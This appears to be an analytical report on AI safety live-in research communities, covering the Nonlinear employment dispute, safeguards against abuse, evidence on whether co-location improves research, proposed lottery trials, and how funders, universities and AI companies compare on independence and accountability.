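| Subject | Former employees' account, as Pace reported it | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $1,000 a month plus expenses | With travel, housing and food, the package was worth about $70,000 a year |
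| Contract | No legal employment | Chloe had a written contract and had agreed to the terms in recorded interviews |
| Living apart | The founders refused requests to live separately | Alice lived and worked elsewhere for two of her four months |
| Isolation | The founders advised them not to spend time with "low value people", including relatives and partners | Chloe's boyfriend lived with the group for two of her five months, and Alice spent a month with her family |
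| Savings | Alice had €700 in her account when she quit | Alice had said that her own business earned about $3,000 a month |
| Drugs | Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | Woods asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy |
| Driving | The founders pressed Chloe to drive without a licence | Chloe wanted to drive, could have taken taxis, and risked only a $50 fine |

### What remains disputed

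Documents could settle some of these disagreements. If Chloe had a written contract, for example, the founders could have shown it to Pace within minutes. They say they offered him evidence of this kind and he refused to look at it before publishing. After six months of work, another week's delay would have done little harm unless it gave the founders time to frighten his sources, as the sources feared. He could have reduced that risk by asking the founders to send the most important documents within a day or two.

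Other disagreements are partly about how to describe events that both sides accept. Nonlinear denies that its founders told Alice not to see her family, but its appendix says they once advised her to postpone a family visit so that she could meet EAs staying with them. She made the visit anyway, and they wished her a good time. Nonlinear also denies telling her not to talk to local people, but says the founders suggested spending less time with "random bartenders" and more with the important EAs they had introduced her to. Both suggestions are weaker than what Pace reported, but an employee might easily hear them as instructions when they come from people who control her job and her home.

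The two sides also agree on the substance of a message that Woods sent Alice after Alice left Nonlinear. In Nonlinear's paraphrase, Woods asked Alice to stop attacking her, and warned that if she had to defend herself by telling the truth, it would end Alice's career. Pace saw this as intimidation. Nonlinear argues that people are entitled to correct damaging lies, and that a warning is kinder than going public at once. Whether Alice was lying matters a great deal, but either way, such a message gives a former employee a reason to keep quiet about her true complaints as well as any false ones.

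Nonlinear makes a fair point that the $1,000 monthly pay is misleading without the free housing and travel. It compares the arrangement to the EA Hotel, where room and board are also most of what residents receive. But the hotel's residents work on their own projects, while Chloe's job included errands and housework for the people she lived with. The founders say she knew this when she applied, and that by her own records it took only about 10% of her time.

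The value of the package also doesn't refute the complaint about dependence, because about $58,000 of the $70,000 came as things that an employee couldn't save and would lose when she left. If she saved her whole stipend for five months, she would have $5,000. If a flight home cost $800 and a deposit and the first month's rent cost $3,000, she would have $1,200 left to live on until she found work. She would have been much freer to leave with a salary of $70,000, even if she had spent most of it on the same houses and flights.

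According to Pace, a friend outside the household urged Chloe to quit and offered to pay for her flights, and Chloe eventually promised to book one by a certain date.

The dispute over how Pace investigated has lasted longer than the dispute over the facts. LessWrong's *Nonlinear (org)* lists later posts on both sides, including "Effective Aspersions", which argues that the investigation went wrong. Nonlinear argues that Pace had committed himself to a conclusion and would have found it hard to change his mind after promising his sources a total of $10,000. The payments make him look less neutral, but he disclosed them, and the two women also spent dozens of hours answering questions.

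A commenter on Pace's post thought both sides put too much weight on character. The commenter argued that EA encourages people to experiment with vague boundaries and then blames them when an experiment fails, instead of noticing beforehand that the arrangement was badly designed. Nonlinear still regards the accusations as almost entirely false or misleading, but it seems to have accepted some of this criticism in practice. All its employees now work remotely, none live with the founders, and it no longer pays people mainly in travel and housing.

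### How common is this?

Public complaints can't be used to estimate how often live-in groups harm people, because some people who had a bad time never complain, and groups where everyone got along are rarely investigated at length. Even within Nonlinear, the complaint rate depends on which employees one counts. The founders stress that only 2 of their 21 employees complained, or about 10%. Pace counted only two employees who had lived with the founders, and both complained. Neither fraction is much evidence about other live-in groups.

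Police records have similar limits. The New York Times' *The AI party house where Silicon Valley networking has a dark side* (2026) reports that police have logged 37 incidents since 2022 at AGI House, an eight-bedroom mansion in Hillsborough, California. At least 17 were about large parties and events. In another, a woman reported that a male resident had pressured her to have sex and that she had climbed over a gate to get away. In 2025, callers asked the police at least four times to check on someone's welfare.

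AGI House and the other houses in the article are part of the AI industry's social scene and are not AI safety communities. Residents are often start-up founders or engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic, and a room can cost $10,000 a month. The Times identified at least 10 such houses, and the owners run many of them for profit. The manager of AGI House said he was unaware of any police reports, and has claimed in court documents that he tried to curb the parties.

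An incident in a police log is not a proven crime. A house that holds big parties will also attract more calls than a quiet one with worse problems. Police logs would probably have missed most of the complaints about Nonlinear and Leverage, which concerned pay, pressure and control. Most residents of AGI House presumably have a separate employer, so they can move out without losing their salary. But many move in to meet influential people, and they may hesitate to complain about someone who could help their career.

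Bullying also happens in charities whose staff don't live together. ACEVO, a British association of charity leaders, collected detailed accounts from victims and made six recommendations for safer workplaces. To find out whether shared housing makes such problems more likely, researchers would have to survey everyone who had worked at a range of live-in and ordinary organisations, including people who left early.

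### Safeguards

Some communities have a community health team that takes confidential reports, gives advice and sometimes bars people from events. CEA has one for effective altruism. Such a team could have helped most with Nonlinear, where several people each knew part of the story. Pace's post came about 14 months after Chloe left, and a team that received the same reports might have connected them sooner. But it couldn't have made the founders change how they paid or housed anyone. It would also have been less useful in Leverage's case if, as the Pareto fellow wrote, some CEA staff were close to the group.

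Outside investigators can be more independent. *Independent Inquiry on the National Lottery Community Fund* describes an investigation by the firm CMP Resolutions after allegations of bullying at the fund, a large British grantmaker. The firm worked to written terms of reference and interviewed 65 people, including board members, senior managers and a representative sample of staff. Pace had no such sample and no power to make anyone cooperate. Donors could easily set aside $30,000, which would have paid for 200 hours of professional work at a hypothetical $150 an hour and equals 5% of what SFF gave Nonlinear in 2022.

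Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee a fair result, especially when the organisation chooses and pays the investigator. Middlesex University's *Investigating the Investigators* surveyed 126 people who had faced workplace investigations in Britain's National Health Service. The vast majority were very dissatisfied with the investigators' confidentiality and impartiality. People under investigation have reason to be unhappy, but some said managers had used the process to punish staff for raising concerns. At Leverage and Nonlinear, it would have been better for a donor or another body that both sides accepted to appoint the investigator than for the founders to do so.

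Written policies are cheaper, but their content matters. Leverage's detailed rules on information made it harder for members to talk to outsiders. Nonlinear says it had a written contract and a policy that encouraged employees to invite friends and family. More useful rules would have barred trainers from managing the people they counselled, set out the hours, cash pay and household duties of anyone living with an employer, and stated that former staff may criticise the organisation. Pace advises anyone who works with Nonlinear's founders to sign a legal contract, keep written copies of every financial agreement and insist on a salary paid into a bank account.

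Separating the landlord from the employer reduces the dependence most directly. If Nonlinear had paid its staff in cash and let them rent their own rooms, an employee could have quit without losing their home, or moved out and kept the job. Leverage's members could have kept their flats after leaving if an unconnected landlord had owned the building. They might still have lost their friends and references, so separate housing is only a partial solution. It also costs more and reduces the closeness that attracts people to these groups.

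Hosts who want everyone to live together could instead promise each person a ticket home and a month's housing after they leave, elsewhere if necessary.

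## Whether living and working together improves research

Residents and donors would have more reason to accept the risks of shared houses if living together clearly improved the work. Organisers tend to treat three separate claims as one: that researchers who live near each other start more collaborations, that freedom from short-term demands leads to bolder research, and that spending time with people in a field draws newcomers into it. Each could be true without the others, and some of the benefits don't require a shared house. For example, a donor could give a researcher who lives alone just as much freedom by funding several years of work.

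### Meeting collaborators

Researchers who work near each other collaborate more, but this may only be because people choose offices near those they already want to work with. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), avoided this problem by assigning scientists to rooms at random. They ran the experiment within a competition for $50,000 medical imaging grants at Harvard and its hospitals. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012, and 402 people took part. Each event had four rooms, where people spent 90 minutes explaining their ideas beside posters or walking around to hear other people's. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find each other.

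Among pairs who attended on the same evening, 0.28% of those in the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms. This 75% increase is about a third of the effect of working at the same hospital. But it rests on only 19 same-room pairs who applied together. About 11 would have done so anyway, so the meetings produced roughly eight new partnerships. If four of the 19 pairs hadn't applied, the increase would have been only about 35%. The result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in some versions of the analysis, but only at the 10% level in others.

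Every application also had to name at least two people, which gave the scientists an immediate reason to look for a partner. The applications show only that scientists planned to do research together.

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied the published papers of researchers who were neighbours for much longer. A 17-year asbestos removal at the Jussieu university campus in Paris forced laboratories to move, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. The moves put 383 pairs of labs in the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

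New neighbours became 3.5 times as likely to publish together, an increase of about 1.5 percentage points a year, or five or six more collaborating pairs out of the 383. The increase didn't appear until at least two years after a move, though some of that delay must be the time it takes to write and publish a paper. When neighbours collaborated, they were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter. They seem to have produced more weak papers too, perhaps because it is easier to start a marginal project with someone down the corridor.

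Some of the new partnerships replaced old ones. During the moves, labs did a smaller share of their campus research with other labs, because work with distant labs fell by more than work with neighbours rose. Catalini suspects that the moves gave labs worse neighbours than they would have picked. A host who selects residents carefully might do better.

The evidence on short meetings comes from a cancelled conference. Because of a hurricane, the American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, after publishing the full programme. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used data on 17,467 academics to test whether people on that programme later wrote papers together as often as expected from earlier years, using a similar conference that went ahead as a comparison.

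Cancelling the meeting reduced a participant's chance of later writing with someone else on the programme by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. But it had no detectable effect on how many papers people published, and many seem to have found other co-authors. The main loss may have been in how well co-authors were matched, since collaborations between people on the cancelled programme were published in journals ranked about five places lower than those from meetings that took place.

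The three studies seem to disagree about who gains most from meeting. In Paris, the increase came mostly from labs that had cited different literature. At Harvard, it was strongest for people in the same clinical area. The political scientists mainly lost partners who worked on the same theme at a different university. These results are fairly consistent if people gain most from meeting someone who has relevant knowledge and whom they wouldn't otherwise have met. If so, the EA Hotel, which takes people who have been working alone, should gain more from putting residents together than a Berkeley house whose residents already share an office and a group of friends.

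Being near each other also seems to matter more for starting a collaboration than for continuing one. Catalini found no significant fall in collaboration between labs that the moves separated. Clancy, whose newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* reviews research on innovation, reaches the same conclusion, though partly based on Catalini's study. Campos and colleagues cite older research on Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet. After universities connected to it, their researchers collaborated more with people elsewhere, and a job at a top university mattered less for productivity.

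This supports programmes that bring people together briefly and then let them work apart, as CAISH does with its opening week in Cambridge. It is weaker support for housing the same group for a year.

### Freedom from short-term demands

The best-known evidence on researchers' freedom comes from medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared about 70 investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with nearly 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied on federal grants. The institute, a large American charity, tolerates early failure and lets its investigators change direction. Federal grants have stricter renewal rules and require applicants to say in advance what they will do.

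After statistical adjustments to make the two groups more alike, the Howard Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than the other group, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. One would expect this from people taking more risks.

However, the institute picks scientists it expects to do exceptional work rather than assigning them at random, and it may notice promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. Its investigators also get generous funding and considerable prestige, so freedom may explain only part of the difference.

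Live-in communities offer less of this kind of freedom than their organisers tend to suggest. The EA Hotel reviews a resident's progress within six weeks, and MATS fellows need a strong project to stay beyond 12 weeks. Even the federally funded scientists, the study's example of people under short-term pressure, usually had grants lasting several years. Colbourn's original offer of two years' free board and the one- to two-year residency Kidd planned at MATS are closer to the Howard Hughes model.

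The Howard Hughes investigators had also shown that they could run a laboratory. A beginner with two free years might do something bold, or might drift, as Colbourn did through much of his PhD. Azoulay and colleagues didn't study beginners, so their work doesn't show which is more common.

### Bringing people into the field

The claim about immersion has the least rigorous evidence, although it is probably the main reason donors pay for these communities. Most of the data come from Open Philanthropy. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by one of its grantmaking teams, describes surveys in 2020 and 2023 that each asked at most a few hundred people what had influenced their careers. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations. Zabel relied on the 2020 survey when she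 defended the purchase of Wytham Abbey.

For its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose work it expected to do more good, and estimated what each organisation had spent per point of impact. In 2023 it asked about a long list of influences by name and had respondents pick their top four. Habryka quoted some of the results in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* while he was raising money, which gave him a reason to choose figures that made Lightcone look good. A dash in the table means he gave no figure.

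| Influence | Cost per impact point, 2020 | Times in a top four, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 | — |
| LessWrong | $46 | 40, excluding Yudkowsky's writing |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 | 125 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Forum | $223 | — |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 | — |
| University groups | — | 90 |
| EA Global and similar conferences | — | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | — | 60 |
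| Yudkowsky's writing | — | 45 |
| Lightcone's work apart from LessWrong | — | 15 |

SPARC, a summer programme where mathematically talented teenagers live on site, came out cheapest. The Center for Applied Rationality, best known for residential workshops, came out most expensive, at thirty times as much, so whether people slept at the venue doesn't explain much. SPARC's figure also understates its cost, because volunteers did most of the work and the estimate leaves out the value of their time.

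The 2023 results provide even less evidence about housing, because they cover 2020 to early 2023, before Lighthaven could have influenced many careers. Habryka divided the mentions by each organisation's budget and got 6.8 per million dollars for Lightcone, slightly more than the 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called this "an abuse of numbers". Of Lightcone's 55 mentions, 40 were for its website.

Open Philanthropy has been fairly open about the surveys' limits. Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey with Zabel, said they had focused on people who were likely to have been influenced recently because they wanted up-to-date information. That approach is sensible for learning which programmes people remember, but it is poorly suited to estimating how often a programme changes anyone's career. The later post also focuses on successes. Its writers acknowledge that this kind of work can do harm, though they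 expect it to do much more good when thoughtful people run it.

Suppose 20 of the 100 people who attend a residency later work in AI safety, compared with 15 of 100 similar people who stayed at home. The residency has then brought five people into the field. But a survey of people in the field would include all 20 attendees, and most of them might honestly name the residency as a major influence, since they learned a lot there and met their future colleagues. The survey would make the effect look up to four times as large as it was.

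Such a survey also misses people who had a bad time and left. The 2020 estimates were for net impact, so they presumably subtracted some of the harm that respondents reported, but they couldn't include reports from people who weren't surveyed.

Open Philanthropy ran the survey, which may also have affected the answers. Sixty people named Open Philanthropy itself among their top influences, and Habryka left that result out of his calculation as an artefact of the survey. Many respondents probably worked, or hoped to work, for organisations that it funded. Even honest answers could be affected, since a survey from a grantmaker naturally reminds people of its grants.

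CEEALAR's productivity figure and MATS's alumni figures lack a comparison group too.

### From laboratories to shared houses

None of the controlled studies included people who lived together. The Paris scientists went home in the evening, and the people at Harvard met once. A shared house adds dinners and weekends, which may lead to more ideas, but it also adds noise, chores and arguments. The studies don't show whether the extra hours together help as much as the first few.

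They also involved people with salaries, careers and colleagues elsewhere. Someone who leaves a job to spend three months in a shared house risks much more than a Harvard doctor who might lose one evening by meeting nobody useful.

Researchers who live and work together may come to think too much alike. Two or more years after moving, the Paris labs began to cite more of the same literature as their new neighbours, while labs that the moves had separated cited less of the same literature as each other. Catalini opens with the economist Robert Solow's recollection that he had expected a career in statistics until he got an office near Paul Samuelson and his interests shifted towards economics. For a newcomer to AI safety, such a shift is much of the point of a residency. But the field is small, and many of its researchers already read the same websites and depend on the same few donors. If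 they also live in the same few houses, they may stop noticing assumptions that an outsider would question.

Campos and colleagues found that conferences connected people who had no colleagues in common, so the field became less divided into cliques. A house that chooses residents through references from existing members is likely to make fewer of these connections than one that takes strangers.

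### A lottery at the admission threshold

Drawing lots among borderline applicants, which would help the EA Hotel judge its results, could work for other hosts too. Boudreau and colleagues managed to build random assignment into a real grant competition, and economists have run a randomised trial of a mentoring workshop for women who were assistant professors. A live-in programme could do something similar:

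1. Staff rank applicants as usual, admit the strongest and reject those who clearly aren't suitable.
2. They put the borderline applicants into a lottery for the remaining places, after explaining this on the application form.
3. A year or two later, someone outside the programme contacts everyone who was in the lottery, whether or not they got in.
4. That person compares the two groups on outcomes chosen before the lottery, such as whether people work in AI safety and how experts rate their best piece of work without knowing who attended.

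The follow-up should also cover burnout, debt and whether people regret applying, so that it is as likely to detect harm as success.

The number of people needed depends on how big an effect the host hopes to detect. Suppose 30% of those who lose the lottery will be working in AI safety after two years, and the host wants to know whether a place raises this to 45%. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm when the programme does nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. With those standards, the number needed in each group is roughly:

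n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share working in the field without a place and p₂ the share with one. The part in square brackets is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.4575, and the squared difference is 0.0225. This gives 160 people in each group. A smaller effect would take many more:

| In the field without a place | In the field with a place | People in each group | Total |
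|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 91 | 182 |
| 30% | 45% | 160 | 320 |
| 30% | 40% | 354 | 708 |

Some people who lose the lottery will get into another programme. If a fifth of them do, and it helps them just as much, 33% of the losing group will end up in the field instead of 30%. The host would then need 256 people in each group to detect the same effect. It should compare everyone who won the lottery with everyone who lost, including winners who never turn up, because dropping them would bring back the differences that the lottery removed.

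MATS is large enough to do this, and its mentors rank many more applicants than it can admit. If each intake put 60 borderline applicants into a lottery for 30 places, six intakes, or two years at the current pace, would supply 360 people. Mentors choose their own fellows, so they would have to agree. A mentor with three places could fill two as usual and let MATS draw the third at random from two candidates who seemed about equally good.

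ML4Good might reach a large enough sample sooner, because its courses last only eight days. Its 18-month grant covered 18 courses. If each filled ten places by lottery from 20 borderline applicants, there would be 360 people to compare. But eight days probably changes fewer careers than 12 weeks, so ML4Good might need the 708 people in the last row, or about 36 courses.

The EA Hotel would struggle to reach 320 people alone. With 40 applicants a year for 20 lottery places, it would need eight years. It could pool its results with other hosts', though their programmes would have to be fairly similar for the combined figure to mean much.

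MATS's review of its own selection suggests that chance already plays a large part in admission near the threshold, though some hosts will feel uneasy about using a lottery. The lottery needn't cost much, because the programme would have filled those places anyway. Paying 320 people $100 each to answer the follow-up survey would cost $32,000, less than MATS spends on one extra fellow.

The result would apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might gain less, because they would have succeeded anyway, or more, because they make better use of good mentors. But borderline applicants would fill any extra places, so the effect on them is what a donor needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a bigger programme.

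A lottery for places can't separate the effect of housing from the effects of the stipend, the mentors and the office. To isolate the effect of housing, a programme could randomly assign fellows who have no strong preference to either a room in shared housing or an allowance of equal value for their own flat, and keep everything else the same.

A cheaper test would copy the Harvard experiment more closely. If MATS assigned 120 fellows at random to flats of four, each intake would have 180 pairs of flatmates and nearly 7,000 other pairs. Suppose 2% of the other pairs later write a paper together. To detect a tripling of that rate, slightly less than the effect Catalini found, MATS would need about 280 pairs of flatmates, or two intakes. Detecting a doubling would take five intakes. MATS would need somewhat larger samples than these because each person appears in many pairs. Fellows could first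 state requirements, such as a quiet flat or sharing only with women, and MATS could then draw lots among people with the same requirements.

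## Independence and accountability compared with universities and AI companies

Even if trials showed that shared housing improves research, outsiders would still want to know who could have influenced the results and who would notice if something went wrong. The table compares donor-funded communities with universities and AI companies on six questions. It gives typical answers, and every column has exceptions.

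| Question | Donor-funded community | University | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the research question? | The resident at the EA Hotel, often the mentor at MATS | Professors, within what grants will pay for | Managers, with some freedom for senior staff |
| Who can stop publication? | Usually only the author, though some hosts have imposed secrecy | Rarely anyone, though a sponsor may be able to delay it | The company |
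| Who can end the money, and how fast? | One or two donors, within months | Governments, sometimes within weeks, and other funders at renewal | Managers, sometimes within days |
| Who checks quality? | Staff, mentors, grantmakers and online readers | Peer reviewers and appointment committees | Colleagues and managers, plus outsiders if the work is published |
| Where does a complaint go? | The host, its board or a community health team | Formal university offices, then funders or courts | Human resources, then regulators or courts |
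| What must they disclose? | Charity accounts, usually without donors' names | Accounts, and often internal records if the university is public | Quarterly accounts if listed, and some safety information |

### Choosing a question and publishing the answer

Residents of the EA Hotel in Blackpool choose their own projects, while some MATS mentors assign theirs. At universities, tenured professors have the most freedom, because a university can normally dismiss them only for a serious reason such as misconduct or a financial emergency. They can spend ten years on an unpopular question, or criticise a donor, and keep their salary. But tenure doesn't pay for assistants or computing, and most university researchers don't have it. A doctoral student whose supervisor's grant specifies the topic may have less choice than an EA Hotel resident.

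Researchers at AI companies work on what their managers consider important, but they can use unreleased models and far more computing power than outside researchers. Some safety questions are hard to study any other way. For example, a researcher might need copies of a model saved at many points during training to find out when it began to deceive its users. MATS's computing budget of up to $16,000 a month pays for many experiments on existing models but wouldn't pay to train a leading one. Outside researchers can choose questions that a company would rather avoid, but they may lack the models or computing power to answer them.

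A company also decides what its employees publish. It has good reasons to keep some results private, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. But it could hold back a result because it was embarrassing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason applied. Confidentiality terms can still apply after an employee leaves. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the demand.

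University researchers can normally publish without anyone's permission, though a corporate sponsor may negotiate time to read a paper and apply for patents before publication. There seems to be no public case of a donor blocking a paper by a resident of a live-in community. Pressure not to publish is more likely to come from the host, as at Leverage, whose members agreed to publish almost nothing.

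### Who can end the money

A community that depends on one donor can run out of money quickly. SFF's refusal in 2023 left the EA Hotel with less than four months' funding. Lightcone lost a major funder when Good Ventures stopped funding a whole area.

University money looked much safer until 2025. That spring, the Trump administration ended nearly all of Harvard's federal research grants. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Reports First Deficit Since Pandemic in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) reports an operating loss of $113 million on revenue of $6.7 billion. A federal judge ruled in September that the cuts were unlawful. The government also froze all National Institutes of Health payments to Brown starting in April, according to the university's *Presidents Financial Report FY25*.

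Both universities could survive this because they had other income. Harvard's endowment, the invested gifts that help pay its costs, grew to $56.9 billion in the same year. Brown drew $370 million from its endowment and finished with a small surplus. But a large endowment does little to help a junior researcher whose salary came from one cancelled grant.

Universities also take money from AI companies and from the donors who fund live-in communities. Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.6 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A university that stands between donor and researcher can protect the researcher from the donor, but it can also end work that the donor would support. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, according to the institute, which closed in 2024.

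AI companies can move faster than universities or live-in communities. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but dissolved the team less than a year later.

### Checking the work and hearing complaints

Before accepting a paper, journals and conferences usually put it through peer review, in which other researchers read it and recommend whether to publish it. Reviewers catch some mistakes, but they seldom repeat the experiments, and they may take months. People in live-in communities can submit papers too, as Gritsevskiy did while working at Cavendish Labs and MATS. Much AI safety research appears first on LessWrong or a company's website, where readers can respond within hours but nobody has to answer them.

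American universities must get an ethics board's approval for most federally funded research on people, and many also require it for other studies. The board examines the risks and what the researchers will tell participants. At a university with such a rule, Leverage's psychological experiments would normally have needed approval and informed consent. A private group that takes no public money often has no such obligation. Ethics boards do less to control dangerous AI research, since an experiment on a model may involve no human participants.

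Universities also have procedures for research misconduct, which in the United States means inventing data, falsifying results or plagiarizing. When someone makes an allegation, the university holds a short inquiry, then a full investigation if the allegation seems to have substance. For research funded by the main federal health agencies, a government office can review the findings and bar a guilty researcher from federal money. However, universities investigate their own staff and may want to protect their reputation and grants. Leverage had a similar conflict of interest when it ran its own inquiry.

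Universities usually handle bullying complaints through a separate office. A doctoral student may hesitate to report a professor who controls their funding and references, for much the same reasons that kept people quiet at live-in groups. But the student probably rents from someone else, and the university has staff who don't work for that professor.

In the Nonlinear dispute, nobody had clear authority over both sides, so they argued on public forums. Charity regulators may step in if trustees misuse a charity's money, but they rarely settle arguments about pay or housework. MATS fellows and most EA Hotel residents aren't employees, so they may not have the full protection of employment law that staff at AI companies usually have. Since January 2026, a Californian law has also protected some employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks.

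### What charity filings reveal

American charities file a public annual return called Form 990. It covers income, spending, the pay of directors and the best-paid staff, many of the grants the charity makes, and certain loans and deals with insiders. Charities also report their largest donors to the tax authority, but they can usually remove the donors' names from the public copy.

Private foundations, which typically get their money from one person or family, have to disclose more. Their tax returns list each grant, so readers can trace gifts from foundations such as Good Ventures. A donor can avoid this by giving personally or through a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity that makes grants at the donor's suggestion. The charity lists the recipients but doesn't have to disclose which donor suggested each grant.

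The Charity Commission publishes accounts and trustees' names for charities in England and Wales. The accounts usually describe dealings with trustees and people connected to them, but they don't have to name ordinary donors. CEEALAR's accounts, for example, don't show how much came from Tallinn.

Filings are also slow to appear. A British charity normally has ten months after its financial year ends to submit its accounts, so a grant it receives on the first day of the year may not appear for 22 months. In the United States, the delay can be slightly longer. Fiscal sponsorship makes money harder to trace, because a sponsored project's income and costs are included in the sponsor's figures.

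Funders' own databases are often quicker and more detailed. Coefficient Giving and SFF list recipients and amounts, and MATS voluntarily names its donors. The funders' lists leave out most rejected applications, and SFF lists recommended amounts, which may differ from what the donor finally pays. Database entries also don't have to mention personal ties, such as the Wytham Abbey grant investigator's seat on the recipient's board.

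British universities and American public universities have to answer many requests for internal records, while private American universities such as Harvard generally don't. A private AI company can keep most of its finances secret, while one listed on the American stock market has to publish quarterly accounts. California also requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state.

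*Philanthropy and global disorder*, a British Academy discussion paper, warns that large foundations may need to become more accountable for how they decide what to fund, as well as for how they made their money. AI safety donors already publish more about their grants than the law requires, but they publish much less about the options they rejected, which is where an outsider would look for bias.

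### Influence without instructions

Donors can change how many researchers work on each topic in a field by choosing which grants to renew, even if they never interfere with a paper and no researcher changes their mind. Suppose 50 researchers study how to control powerful AI and another 50 study how to slow its development. Each year, donors renew 80% of the first group's grants and 50% of the second's, and nobody replaces those who leave. After two years, 32 people remain in the first group and about 12 in the second, so the first group has grown from half of the field to more than 70%.

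This may be what a good funder should do, if the first group's work really is more promising. But later donors may see many people working on control and take that as independent evidence that experts prefer it, when some of those experts are there because people who disagreed with them lost their funding.

Applicants also try to guess what donors want. Someone who thinks a funder dislikes a topic may never propose it, leaving no rejection in the funder's records. Researchers may be slow to criticise a donor's investments or friends for the same reason. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic, so researchers' willingness to criticise that company is a useful test of this. Donors could commission an anonymous outside survey of grantees to find out which projects they had dropped, and why.

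Having several donors helps only if they make decisions independently. FAR.AI, a Berkeley non-profit that does AI safety research and runs a shared office, secured more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025 and said this mix would help it stay independent. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI companies supports.

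Having five funders is safer than having one, but two of the five in FAR.AI's announcement may depend partly on the same fortune, because Open Philanthropy provided most of the money to start CSET. The announcement also doesn't give the amount from each funder. The share of next year's budget that would remain if the largest donor left would be more informative than the number of funders. For MATS in 2025, that share would have been about 4%, counting Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as one donor.

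### Experts who move to AI companies

AI companies now compete strongly with both universities and donor-funded groups for staff. In June 2026, Celia Ford listed several recent moves in the newsletter issue *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had gone to Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had joined OpenAI.

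Median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. MATS's stipend is closer to academic pay, equivalent to about $83,000 a year. Ford thinks access may attract people more than money, because company employees can see new models and take part in decisions that outsiders learn about later, if at all.

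She compares these moves to the "revolving door" between regulators and the businesses they regulate. An expert who hopes to work for a company may soften their criticism years before applying. Once there, they spend most of their time with colleagues who broadly support what the company is doing, and their views may drift. Many MATS alumni have also joined AI companies, so donor-funded programmes don't reliably keep independent experts outside those companies.

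Ford acknowledges that academics have bad incentives too, and that staff at leading AI companies have been surprisingly willing to criticise their employers in public. Her six examples can't show whether the jobs changed anyone's views, since some of these people may have joined because they already agreed with the company. Comparing what they published in the two years before and after moving would be better evidence. Even if their opinions stayed the same, they would have less freedom to publish what they learned, and universities would have fewer people to review the companies' claims.

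### A public alternative

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project began with just over £15 million and had reached £27 million for 60 projects by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so no more than about 7.5% succeeded. The average of £450,000 per project would cover about 33 people for a year at the EA Hotel.

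The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the selection process:

1. Reviewers score a short proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team can deliver it.
2. Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor from the institute. In the first round there were 101 of them.
3. A panel that doesn't include the sponsors assesses the full applications. Each funder may also use its own criteria.

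Keeping sponsors off the final panel is a simple safeguard, because people tend to favour a proposal that they helped to write.

The project is less independent of companies than its government website might suggest. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as supporters. Philanthropic backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which gave the EA Hotel its emergency grant in 2024. One member of the advisory board works at Google DeepMind. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board.

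The advisory board also includes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who founded LawZero, one of the 60 grant recipients. LawZero may well have deserved the money, and it is unclear whether Bengio or the board helped choose the recipients. The institute could remove the doubt by publishing its conflict-of-interest rules and a list of who recused themselves from which decisions, as SFF partly does.

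The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project sets stricter terms for researchers than most donors to live-in communities do. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) states that any limits on publication will depend on the funder and the project. If a team can't finish, funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. A researcher who moves to another university loses the agreement. Funders normally pay monthly, after the work is done, so a host institution has to cover the costs first.

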